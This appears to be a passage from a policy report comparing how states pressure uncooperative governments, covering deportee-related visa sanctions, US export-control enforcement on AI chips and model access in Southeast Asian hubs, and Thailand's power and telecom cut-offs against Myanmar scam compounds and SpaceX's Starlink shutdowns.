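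Refusal to take back deportees has also become one of several grounds for general travel bans. Since January 2026 the United States has fully or partly suspended visas for nationals of 39 countries, according to the State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations lists terrorism, the number of visitors who overstay and past refusals to accept deportees as reasons for the ban on Burkina Faso. Such a government can accept every deportee and still face the ban, so the ban gives it little reason to accept them.

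Burkina Faso also refused a different request to take deportees from other countries. Its military government called the proposal "indecent", and the United States paused visas at its embassy in Ouagadougou, according to Legit.ng's *US Full List of African Countries That Refuse to Accept Deportees*. International law obliges countries to accept their own citizens, but not citizens of other countries.

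### The European Union's visa measures

The European Union has a milder system. Under Article 25a of its Visa Code, which has applied since February 2020, the European Commission assesses at least once a year how well other countries take back their nationals, using measures such as the share of return decisions that end in a return. If a country does badly, the Council, which represents the member governments, can make visas slower and more expensive for its people but cannot stop them altogether. Countries that cooperate well can get cheaper and faster visas, a reward that section 243(d) does not offer.

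The Gambia was again the first target. In October 2021 the Council stopped issuing multiple-entry visas to most Gambians and suspended the usual 15-day limit on processing times. In December 2022 it raised their visa fee from €80 to €120. It restored the normal fee in 2024 because cooperation had improved, but kept the 2021 restrictions. Progress took years, whereas Guyana, which faced a much smaller request, had complied in two months. The European measures also fell mainly on ordinary travelers, who have little influence over how quickly their government issues documents.

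The Commission had proposed measures against Bangladesh and Iraq at the same time, but the Council did not adopt them. The Commission later reported better cooperation from Bangladesh. As with the American list, the threat or the talks that went with it could have caused the improvement.

### Belarus and Serbia as transit hubs

All these measures except the one over Burkina Faso's refusal aimed to make a government take back its own citizens, whereas a hub that polices Chinese customers is acting against foreigners. The EU has twice pressured governments in a similar position, because people from other countries were passing through their territory to reach the EU.

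In 2021 Belarus made it easy for Iraqis, Syrians and others to fly to Minsk, and its authorities helped many of them reach the borders of Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. In November the EU suspended the parts of a visa agreement that gave Belarusian officials simpler and cheaper visas. This had little chance of working, because President Alexander Lukashenko was retaliating for earlier and much heavier EU sanctions. Pressure on the countries people were flying from was more effective. Iraq had stopped direct flights to Minsk in August. On November 12 Turkey barred Iraqi, Syrian and Yemeni citizens from flights to Belarus, and within a week Iraq began flying its people home. Some people kept trying to cross by other routes in later years.

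Serbia allowed visa-free entry to citizens of several countries, including India, Tunisia and Burundi, and some of them traveled on to the EU to claim asylum. In October 2022 the EU warned that Serbians could lose the visa-free travel they gained in 2009. Serbia gave way, bringing back visas for Tunisians and Burundians in November and for Indians at the start of 2023. Detected illegal crossings on the Western Balkan route fell from about 145,000 in 2022 to about 100,000 in 2023. Most of the people crossing came from Syria, Afghanistan or Turkey, though, so the new visa rules explain only part of the fall.

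The EU could offer Serbia much more than it could offer Belarus, since Serbia is also a candidate for membership. The EU's request was easy to meet too, because Serbia only had to change a list of nationalities, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

### Visas and AI access

A government cannot tell from BIS's general criteria for the five countries when it has done enough. BIS could make its requests for cooperation on chips as specific as the one to Guyana, for example by asking a hub to locate certain servers, or identify the owners of certain companies, before a fixed date. Malaysia acted within a day once it had names from the Entity List.

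Graded steps would also carry over to chips and AI models, but they are harder to aim at the right people. A visa order can begin with the officials who are holding up the travel documents, but a refused chip license hurts a local company that may have no say in its government's policy. The June order on Anthropic's models was even less targeted. Telecommunications cut-offs, such as those on the Thai–Myanmar border, have the same problem. BIS could come closer to the visa model by first restricting licenses for data centers that the hub's government owns or sponsors.

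A hub's government also needs to know what would end the pressure. The Gambia waited about seven months for relief after ICE upgraded it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), Sierra Leone was still under sanctions after ICE rated it cooperative, because the United States wanted to see a lasting process first. Checking that an improvement lasts is reasonable, but a government that gets nothing for improving has less reason to keep it up. BIS could name the evidence that would take a country off its list of five.

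The main difference between visas and AI models is that only the US government can issue an American visa, while many companies sell access to models, and open-weight models can be used without a seller's permission. A threat to cut off a hub's access to models is therefore credible only if the main companies act together, and even then it is weaker than a threat to withhold visas. Chips are more like visas, because BIS can refuse a license for any advanced American chip, whoever sells it.

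The rule against applying for a visa elsewhere would work poorly for AI models for a similar reason. A consular officer sees a passport and can ask why a Cambodian official is applying in Bangkok, but a model company sees an account with a business address. If the company cut off Malaysian customers, a Malaysian firm could sign up through an affiliate in Thailand, and the company would have to investigate the affiliate's ownership to notice.

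The United States also wants longer-lasting cooperation from a hub. Guyana had to issue 112 documents once, whereas Malaysia would have to turn away Chinese customers for as long as the American rule lasts, with no international obligation to do so. The kind of pressure used on Guyana is better suited to obtaining single acts, such as handing over company records or letting inspectors into a particular building.

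## Enforcement that does not depend on the hub

A hub's government can decline to inspect a data center or share company records, but it cannot make an American manufacturer ship more chips, so BIS can put pressure on the companies that sell chips and the operators that want them. BIS still needs information from inside the hub, such as who owns a customer or where a server is, and the hub's government often has the best evidence.

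### Customer checks and the presumption of knowledge

A case usually starts when a data center orders servers. Under the November 2026 rule, the supplier must get the results of the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. Holland & Knight reads this requirement as covering more than ownership, since one company can control another without holding most of its shares.

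A supplier has to trace a tenant's owner one company at a time. Suppose a tenant is registered in Malaysia, and the register there lists its shareholder as a company in the British Virgin Islands. The islands' register does not show shareholders to the public, so the supplier has to ask the tenant for an ownership chart or the group's audited accounts. A commercial database may have the missing information if the parent is publicly traded, but is less likely to if it is a private startup.

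The tenant or the data center may refuse to answer. In 2025 BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a customer would not disclose its headquarters or ultimate parent, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. The new rule extends this warning to the data center's own customers. Under the new rule, if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, that failure "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a forbidden use, as quoted in The National Law Review. The supplier then needs a license unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

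BIS normally has to show what a seller knew, and the proof may be in records the hub will not hand over. The presumption lets BIS act when a question goes unanswered, so the companies that want the sale have to find the records. Many refusals to answer will be innocent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need. Operators can renegotiate those contracts, though, and the risk of losing their chip supply is a good reason to try.

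The presumption works less well when a data center lies about its owner than when it doesn't answer, because a supplier with no reason to doubt a harmless-sounding name may ship. The system also relies on honest suppliers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. If the charges are true, a senior person at the supplier knew where the servers were going.

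Suppliers must also tell recipients that switching to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. This notice makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance.

Suppliers have more reason to take these duties seriously than they did two years ago. BIS puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. A pending bill would quadruple the maximum fines, according to Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS's head of enforcement has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten.

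### End-use checks

If the paperwork leaves doubts, BIS can send an officer to do an end-use check, which staff in the United States then rate. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes three ratings. "Favorable" means the customer complies, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the customer would not cooperate or the officer could not find it.

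If BIS cannot verify a customer through a check, it can put the customer on its Unverified List. Diaz Trade Law notes that this requires no finding of wrongdoing. Suppliers can no longer use license exceptions to ship to a company on that list. Before shipping the company goods that need no license, they must get a signed statement from it saying how it will use the goods and that it is willing to accept a check.

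A government can block a check by never arranging the visit. On October 7, 2022, the day BIS issued its first broad chip controls on China, Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, set out a policy for such cases. If a government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government still prevents the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose nearly all access to American goods because of its government's inaction, after about four months plus BIS's processing time.

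The first results, in December 2022, depended on what each government had to lose. BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them. Russia had less to lose because it was already under heavy sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. It still prevented checks, so BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Malaysia and Singapore are more like China, since their companies want American chips and would press their governments to let the inspectors in.

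### BIS's capacity

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them. BIS had 25 such officers when it made its 2027 budget request, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). With 25 officers, each would have averaged about 65 checks a year, on everything from machine tools to AI servers. An earlier Senate report counted only 11 officers worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*.

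In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery. That is roughly one in 10,000, though most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection. The inspector general's findings on follow-up are more worrying. Of the 642 checks BIS approved there over five years, 99 were still listed as open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and the other 76 had passed BIS's own deadlines for closing a case. Thirteen of the 76 had unfavorable results, yet staff had not added the Chinese companies to the watch list BIS uses to screen later license applications.

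The audit attributes these lapses to poor supervision at BIS. The database does not alert anyone when a check is overdue, and managers learned of the problem only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations. A separate audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), on the controls against Russia and Belarus, also found that staff did not always follow up on bad results. Even if hubs cooperated more, BIS might therefore not act on the resulting reports.

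The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's enforcement arm had grown by 76 positions to 247, while its licensing side had grown by one to 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). GAO also found that trade promotion staff sometimes perform end-use checks on firearms, so they may introduce an American exporter to a foreign dealer and later have to inspect that dealer. The same conflict of interest could arise with servers wherever BIS relies on such staff.

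In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, and for 40 more officers abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) notes that Congress will decide the final budget.

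The November rule also adds to BIS's licensing work. BIS handled about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. At that speed, a data center that applies after mid-December to keep serving its Chinese customers will still be waiting at the February deadline.

### Letters to individual companies

Lawyers call BIS's individual license notices, like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June, "is-informed" letters. Under the new rule, BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that specified chips will go to a data center serving restricted companies above the limit, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS doesn't have to prove that anyone has broken a rule, or publish the letter or the intelligence behind it.

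Letters work quickly against a large supplier. In April 2025 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, and every H20 comes from Nvidia. Letters work less well against a single data center, which can buy the same servers from several dealers. BIS has to write to each dealer, and a dealer without a letter is bound only by the general rules. BIS also needs to know which data center to name, and if the hub shares nothing, BIS has to rely on intelligence, suppliers' reports or journalists.

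### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

An Entity List entry binds everyone who supplies the listed company with goods covered by American export rules, wherever the supplier is. Officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. To add a company, they need "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe it acts against American security or foreign policy interests. This is a much lower standard than a criminal court's. Singapore's police could not prove a false declaration by Megaspeed's former chief executive, but BIS could still list the company.

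BIS can list a company for evading an end-use check. Export Compliance Daily reported that in October 2024 BIS announced it was adding 26 parties in China, Egypt, Pakistan and the UAE, some of them for this reason. In 2025 it added 142. Licenses for listed companies have also become much harder to get. BIS says it granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing down business in sanctioned countries, whereas the Biden administration granted more than 2,100. But more evidence from hubs would have made little difference during the long pause in new listings that began after early October 2025, when BIS was holding back listings that the agencies had already approved for more than 100 companies.

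A company on the Entity List can set up a new company and buy through it. Until September 2025, an entry covered only the company it named, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could usually keep buying. That month BIS published the *affiliates rule*, which extended each entry to any company in which listed parties directly or indirectly own at least 50 percent. Their shares are added together, so the rule covers a firm in which one listed company holds 30 percent and another holds 25 percent. A supplier that knows a buyer has a listed owner but does not know the size of the stake must find out or get a license.

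BIS suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension ran until November 9, 2026. Unless BIS extended it, the rule has applied again since November 10.

For advanced chips, the affiliates rule adds little against Northlake, whose subsidiaries already need a license because their ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The rule matters more when the listed company has its headquarters in a hub, as Megaspeed does, because its subsidiaries may have no Chinese parent on paper. BIS named several of Megaspeed's related companies individually in November, which covers them whether or not the rule is in force. If the rule is still suspended, BIS would have to find and name any others itself.

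### Import restrictions

The November rule also threatens governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions first among the possible consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion". A government can't escape this threat by refusing to help, because its refusal could be the evidence that it tolerates evasion.

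BIS runs the investigations that could lead to such restrictions under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It has opened 12 of them since January 2025, including one on semiconductors. But the law concerns the effects of the imports themselves, so using it to punish Malaysia for renting computers to Chinese companies would stretch it. Restrictions could also hurt American buyers, since many of the chips they import are packaged and tested in Malaysia. The threat is more believable against a country that sells the United States little it needs.

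### Locating chips and watching accounts

A chip can help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

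If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A thief cannot fake a faster answer with a relay in Singapore, because the relay does not have the chip's key and so must still wait for the chip to answer.

Checking a chip's location by timing its replies needs no help from the hub's government, but a slow reply proves little, since a congested network also causes delays. The method also can't reliably tell Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, even though shipping chips from one to the other requires a license. Nvidia developed such location software in 2025, but installing it was optional, and a smuggler would not choose to do so. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, proposed making location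 checks mandatory. The chips that Northlake rents in Johor would pass even mandatory checks.

American investigators have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker can show that a crate went on from Malaysia to China, which is evidence for an American prosecution even if the Malaysian authorities do not help. But investigators have to choose the right shipment in advance, and smugglers who know about trackers can search for them.

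For model accounts, the supplier already has the evidence on its own servers, including the internet addresses, payment details, timing and prompts behind each request. Anthropic used such data to attribute the February 2026 distillation campaigns to three Chinese companies. But a supplier sees a reseller as one customer, and it cannot find out who registered a shell company if the papers are false. Anthropic linked almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, so closing any one of them did little to hinder the operators.

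| Tool | Evidence it needs | Who supplies the evidence | Effect if the hub withholds help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer checks | Who owns the data center's customers | Operator and tenants | False answers are hard to expose |
| End-use check | A visit to the chips and their papers | BIS officer and the company | No visit, and the 60-day periods begin |
| Individual letter | Signs of an unacceptable risk | Intelligence, suppliers, the press | BIS may not know which data center to name |
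| Entity List | Specific facts about the company | Several US agencies | The owners can reopen under another name |
| Affiliates rule | Ownership percentages | Company records and databases | Hidden owners stay hidden |
| Import restrictions | Signs that a government tolerates evasion | US agencies | The refusal strengthens the case |
| Location check | Signed and timed answers | The chip itself | Nobody can seize a chip that has moved |
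| Account monitoring | Logs and payment details | The model company | The people behind false accounts stay out of reach |

### A data center that will not name a tenant's owner

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor rents 2,000 H100s to a local company. Northlake secretly owns the tenant through a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The operator orders 1,000 newer chips from an American dealer, which asks who owns the tenant. The operator replies that its contract forbids it to say.

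The dealer is now presumed to know that the chips are for a restricted use. If the tenant rented only 200 H100s, the dealer might resolve the doubt without the owner's name. Those chips amount to about 3.2 million TPP, so the data center would stay below the 12 million limit even if the tenant's owner were Chinese, provided that it could account for its other customers. But 2,000 H100s amount to almost 32 million TPP, so the dealer needs the owner's name or a license. A shipment to a Malaysian operator needs a license in any case, and BIS is unlikely to favor an application with an unnamed tenant of that size.

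An operator that badly wants the new chips will press the tenant for an answer or stop serving it. Another might cancel the order and keep renting out the chips it has, and without a new sale, no supplier has to ask questions. If the tenant is restricted, the operator needs a license to continue the service, but BIS can't enforce that requirement until it learns who the tenant is.

BIS could ask to inspect the building. If Malaysia agrees, the officer finds the 2,000 H100s where they should be, but may rate the check "unverified" if the operator will not show who uses them. If Malaysia never arranges the visit, the two 60-day periods run, and in those 120 days the tenant's chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at full speed, a fifth of the threshold in the old control on model weights.

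BIS could meanwhile write to the operator's known suppliers, and later put the operator on the Entity List. The operator would lose access to new chips and spare parts, and probably lose many of its other customers. But the 2,000 H100s could still run for years, so an operator with one large tenant and no plans to grow might accept the listing.

The Malaysian government could find out faster who owns the tenant, although its company register would show only the holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The tenant's bank in Malaysia should know more, because rules against money laundering require banks to ask who ultimately owns a corporate customer. Unlike a visiting export control officer, Malaysian authorities can order the bank to answer or question the tenant's directors under threat of prosecution.

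## Telecommunications cut-offs on the Thai–Myanmar border

A supplier that cannot identify its customers in a hub can stop serving the hub altogether. Thailand has done this to Myanmar border towns where criminal gangs run online scams, cutting off electricity, internet and fuel at various times since 2023. The gangs turned to Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, which then disabled thousands of terminals. The local authorities cooperated only partly because they were earning money from the gangs. The effects are easier to measure than those of restrictions on rented chips, because outsiders can photograph the scam compounds from space and count the phones online there.

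### The compounds and their landlords

About 30 scam compounds stand along the Thai–Myanmar border. Most are around Myawaddy, a trading town in Myanmar's Kayin State, across the Moei River from the Thai town of Mae Sot. Workers in the compounds, many of them trafficked and held by force, befriend strangers online and persuade them to put money into fake investments.

Myanmar's military government controls the border area only loosely. *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports that most of the scam compounds operate under the protection of the Karen Border Guard Force (BGF), a militia allied with the military. The BGF reportedly earned $192 million a year from scammers and other businesses in Shwe Kokko, one of the largest compound towns, and paid half of it to the military (*Thailand Cuts Off Internet, Mobile Phone Connections to Myanmar Scam Hub*,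 The Diplomat, 2024). The militia says it only leases out land. In May 2024 it ordered foreigners in online businesses to leave by the end of October, but few did.

The compounds depended on Thailand for most of what they needed to operate. Thailand's state utility, the Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA), sold power across the border. Thai phone towers covered the Myanmar side of the river, and cables, many of them illegal, carried internet traffic. Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) identifies a BGF major's company as a key supplier of electricity to the compounds, so a power cut also threatened the militia's income.

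### The cuts of 2023 and 2024

Thailand first cut power at Myanmar's request. Myanmar's embassy in Bangkok told Thailand that it would not renew the BGF major's contract to buy power, and in June 2023 the PEA stopped supplying Shwe Kokko and the area around KK Park, another large compound. The contract for Shwe Kokko had allowed 8,000 kilowatts. *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar* (Phaicharoen and Boonreak) recounts reports that the BGF's leader had threatened to close the main border crossing in retaliation.

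Thai authorities cut cross-border internet access shortly afterwards. For weeks the compounds looked idle by day, but a Thai soldier told Frontier Myanmar (*Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown*) that the lights came on at night. The gangs had switched to generators, and much of the fuel came from Thailand, which had stopped supplying electricity but not diesel. Justice For Myanmar saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state-owned oil company had supplied the BGF major's business.

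Between December 2022 and December 2024, more than a hundred new structures went up in the main development at Shwe Kokko, according to satellite images analyzed by Justice For Myanmar. Night-time light there kept increasing, and the group concluded that the power cut apparently had little effect. Pinkaew Laungaramsri, a sociologist at Chiang Mai University, told Brunwasser (*Final crackdown?*) that the gangs had backup power and that Thai agencies had failed to coordinate. She also said the BGF and some Thai officials had a financial interest in restoring the supply quickly.

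In May 2024 Thailand's telecommunications regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), announced that it had disconnected the internet cables and mobile signals serving Shwe Kokko. It also ordered Thai operators to remove antennas near the borders or turn them to cover only Thailand. These measures made illegal connections more valuable. That year Thai rangers found a buried cable about 11.5 kilometers long running into Myanmar, according to Thai PBS World (2024). In December officials found 16 more cables strung across the bridge at Mae Sot. The Nation Thailand's *NBTC, police dismantle massive illegal cable network* describes this as the largest such seizure in the country.

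The gangs could also switch to Starlink, which no one in Thailand could disconnect. Its terminals are flat dishes that fit in a backpack and connect directly to satellites. Michelle Moore of Global Alms, a charity in Mae Sot, said she began seeing the dishes on compound roofs in 2023, after Thailand's first brief attempt to disrupt the gangs' internet and phone service.

### The cut of February 5, 2025

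In early January 2025 a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, was found in Myanmar after traffickers lured him to Thailand with a fake acting job. Chinese tourists began avoiding Thailand, and China pressed the Thai government to act. Thai agencies first argued over who had the authority to act. Bangkok Post's *Anutin seeks clarity on Myanmar power cuts* reports that Interior Minister Anutin Charnvirakul asked the National Security Council for the legal steps, while the council insisted it had no authority to declare areas of a neighboring country dangerous.

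The council approved the cut on February 4. The next morning the PEA switched off five connections to the border towns of Myawaddy, Tachileik and Payathonzu. The connections had carried a total of 20.37 megawatts and earned the PEA about 50 million baht ($1.4 million) a month, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Thailand also cut internet links and banned exports of 11 kinds of goods to the area, including fuel, generators, batteries and solar panels. The power cut was planned to last six months, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut* (2025).

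Anutin said that sales could resume if Myanmar officially promised to keep Thai power from the scam centers. Myanmar's government could easily make that promise, but it barely controls the area. Anutin also said it was no longer Thailand's concern if Myanmar found power elsewhere, because "no one can accuse us of being involved". The cut could immediately end Thailand's own part in the business, but it would not necessarily stop the scams.

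Generators were running in Myawaddy on the first night, so the cut-off made power more expensive but not unavailable. If the five connections ran at full load, the PEA was charging roughly 3.4 baht per kilowatt-hour. A large generator burns around 0.3 liters of diesel to produce that much, which would have cost about 18 baht at the 60 baht a liter that drivers were paying in Payathonzu that week. A household would struggle to pay five times as much for electricity, but a business that takes in millions of dollars from its victims could afford it.

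### Immediate and lasting effects

The most quoted measurement is a 40 percent fall at Shwe Kokko, but it has at least three versions. The Star's *Will Thailand successfully purge call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* reports it as a drop in the town's electricity consumption. Bangkok Post's *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025) reported that about 40 percent of the lights normally visible there were off on the first night. Two weeks later Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, gave the same percentage for electricity consumption across the affected areas. None of the three versions came with an explanation of how the figure was measured, and Thai meters cannot record what generators in Myanmar produce. Thailand had also ended its Shwe Kokko contract in 2023, and Prachatai lists no direct line to the town among the five connections. Any Thai power that Shwe Kokko lost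 in 2025 had probably come through Myawaddy.

Satellite images suggest a larger immediate effect. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared night-time light in early February with that on February 20 and found that it fell by about 52 percent at the main Shwe Kokko development and about 90 percent at other compounds. *China's satellite images capture how nights in Myawaddy dimmer after power cuts* (2025), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports these figures as a decline in electricity supply. China had pushed for the cut. Comparing two dates also cannot show whether the light fell because compounds lost power, gangs turned off lights, or buildings emptied during the police operations of the same weeks.

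Those operations led to the release of about 7,000 people from 29 countries, according to The Star's *Portable internet helps Asia scam centres bypass blackouts*. Pressure clearly helped to free them, though the power cut was only part of it. Chinese officials had visited the border, and Thai investigators were seeking arrest warrants for three senior BGF figures, including its leader. The BGF, which had profited from the compounds, then helped to empty some of them. But in July 2025 a senior Thai police officer, Thatchai Pitaneelabutr, conceded that as many as 100,000 people might still be working in the scam centers.

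By then the compounds were online, and they may never have lost access. The International Justice Mission (IJM), an American group that combats trafficking, used phone data from advertising tools and mobile networks to count Starlink connections in eight compounds in and around Myawaddy. It found 2,492 in April 2025, more than double the number in April 2024, according to The Nation Thailand's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025). IJM's analyst thought this was probably an underestimate. Both the 2024 and the 2025 cuts happened between those dates, so the count cannot show which of them drove more gangs to Starlink. Some of the increase would have happened without any cuts, because the industry was growing and Starlink was spreading throughout Myanmar.

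C4ADS, an American research group, examined satellite images of 21 known compounds in Myawaddy Township and found construction or expansion at 14 of them between January and December 2025, Kinetz reports. Owners who expected the cuts to ruin their business would probably not have paid for new buildings, though the buildings do not prove that scammers were working in them. Some compounds also had solar panels, which Justice For Myanmar could not find on any compound in March. The 2025 cut may therefore have made the next one less effective.

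### SpaceX disables terminals

Unlike Thailand, SpaceX could end a connection remotely, whoever controlled the territory. It had no license to operate in Myanmar, so users there registered smuggled terminals in countries where Starlink was licensed, such as Malaysia or Indonesia, and paid $100 a month or more. Northlake's subsidiary gets its OpenAI account in much the same way, through an address in a permitted place, but a Starlink terminal, unlike an account, has to be where its user is.

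On October 20, 2025, Myanmar's military announced that it had raided KK Park, detained 2,198 people and seized 30 sets of Starlink equipment. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* reports that Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice president, said the next day that the company had cut off more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. She did not say when it had done so. Residents near the compounds had been losing their connections since October 16, according to Mon News' *Residents along Thai-Myanmar border face renewed internet blackouts*, so SpaceX had probably started cutting off terminals before the raid. A U.S. congressional committee had already begun investigating the company.

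The similarity between the 2,500 kits and IJM's 2,492 connections does not show that SpaceX cut off nearly everyone, because IJM's count came from phone data and covered eight compounds, and one terminal can serve about a hundred people. Kinetz found two compounds still using Starlink in December. A worker at one of them said that three terminals had stopped working after the announcement but a fourth had not. At least some of the workers missing from KK Park had moved, and one company took dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to a nearby compound.

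Some gangs were also using cables from Thailand. On January 9, 2026, Thai police and the regulator cut a fiber-optic cable under the Moei River and found another leading toward Shwe Kokko, according to The Nation Thailand's *Cyber police, NBTC cut cross-border internet links in Tak raids* (2026). Later that month, after an internet provider reported abnormal traffic, police raided three buildings in Mae Sot that were sending signals across the river, according to Thai Examiner's *Mae Sot Police raid and smash internet transmission facilities* (2026). In March the provider True Corporation reported another link. These finds are the main evidence for a return to cable. They show that cables were in use after SpaceX's cut-off, but not how many compounds had gone back to them or whether some had been using them all along.

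| Cut | What the gangs lost | What replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Thai power at Shwe Kokko and KK Park, then internet | Generators running on Thai fuel; the first Starlink dishes |
| 2024 | Legal and illegal cables, and mobile signals | Other illegal cables and more Starlink |
| February 2025 | Power, internet, fuel and equipment from Thailand | Generators with smuggled fuel, some solar panels, Starlink |
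| October 2025 | More than 2,500 Starlink terminals | Remaining terminals, cables from Thailand, moves to other sites |

### What closing the satellite route added

SpaceX's action took away some of the gangs' backup connections. Any traffic that returned to cable passed through Thailand again, where providers could notice it and police could get a search warrant. This helped because nobody on the Thai side can see what passes between a dish in Myanmar and a satellite. But the gain depended on keeping the satellite route closed, and SpaceX did not keep it closed.

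Starlink was still the leading internet provider in Myanmar in 2026, including for scam centers, according to an investigation by the Associated Press and the television program *Frontline* in CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love*. Satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds built deep inside the country after the crackdown of late 2025. Device data showed scammers using Starlink at 13 or more of them between early March and the end of May. The others may have had different connections, or the data may have missed them.

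The move inland took the gangs out of reach of Thai cables and probably made some of them more dependent on Starlink. SpaceX could therefore have more influence over them than it had over the border compounds. In May 2026 it joined a four-day operation by an American task force against scam centers that seized satellite terminals and decommissioned servers. But in the period covered by the data, the gangs had some access to both Thai cables and Starlink, so it is unclear from this case what a lasting closure of both would have done.

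Some gangs stayed near the border. In July 2026 scammers left one area south of Myawaddy after the military warned the armed group that controlled it to cut ties with them. Many went to Payathonzu, one of the three towns where Thailand had cut the power in 2025, and workers there were building new compounds around the clock using generators, according to Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026).

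### Thailand's rules of May 2026

Thailand has since moved from cutting particular cables to regulating all its telecommunications companies. Under rules that took effect on May 16, 2026, a foreigner can register at most three SIM cards with each provider and must do so in person with identity papers. Providers must also block unlicensed devices that hold four or more SIM cards, which scammers use to route large numbers of calls through the Thai network. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Tightens Telecom Registration, Data, and IP Address Rules* (2026) adds that companies with an international license may no longer use Thai internet addresses to provide service abroad, except to roaming customers.

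The ban on foreign use of Thai IP addresses is probably the most useful of these measures for the border, because the regulator only has to show that an address is in use abroad, for example in Shwe Kokko, and not that the customer is a scammer. The ban does not cover Starlink's own addresses, and it may do little to deter people who already break the law by laying cables under a river. To detect illegal cables, Thailand still relies on providers to report unusual traffic.

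### The cost to residents

The 2025 power cut affected about 7,500 households, 45 schools and five hospitals in Tachileik alone, according to Bangkok Post's sources. In Payathonzu, the price of diesel rose from 35 to 60 baht a liter, while casinos kept running on their own generators. Much of Myawaddy outside the town center had already been without regular electricity since fighting damaged a substation in December 2023, so the ban on fuel exports hurt more there than the power cut did.

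The loss of Starlink has been more dangerous because Myanmar's military has shut down the internet in many areas held by its opponents, and an estimated 13 million people rely on Starlink. SpaceX's action in October 2025 targeted terminals near suspected compounds, but from the summer of 2026 the cuts reached much further. Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) cites a report by the Myanmar group Athan that more than 20 percent of the Starlink devices in Myanmar have lost service since June. The areas affected include Sagaing, Kachin and Rakhine, far from the Thai border.

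On November 7, 2026, aircraft bombed a school and houses in a village in Sagaing, killing 11 people, including four children. Local resistance forces had learned of the attack beforehand, but a resident told Radio Free Asia that the warning came too late because the village had no Starlink connection. About a month earlier, people in another village had received a warning in time to leave, and nobody was hurt. Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026) describes a similar failure at a mine on September 1, where an air strike killed five people after someone had disconnected a terminal in the warning system.

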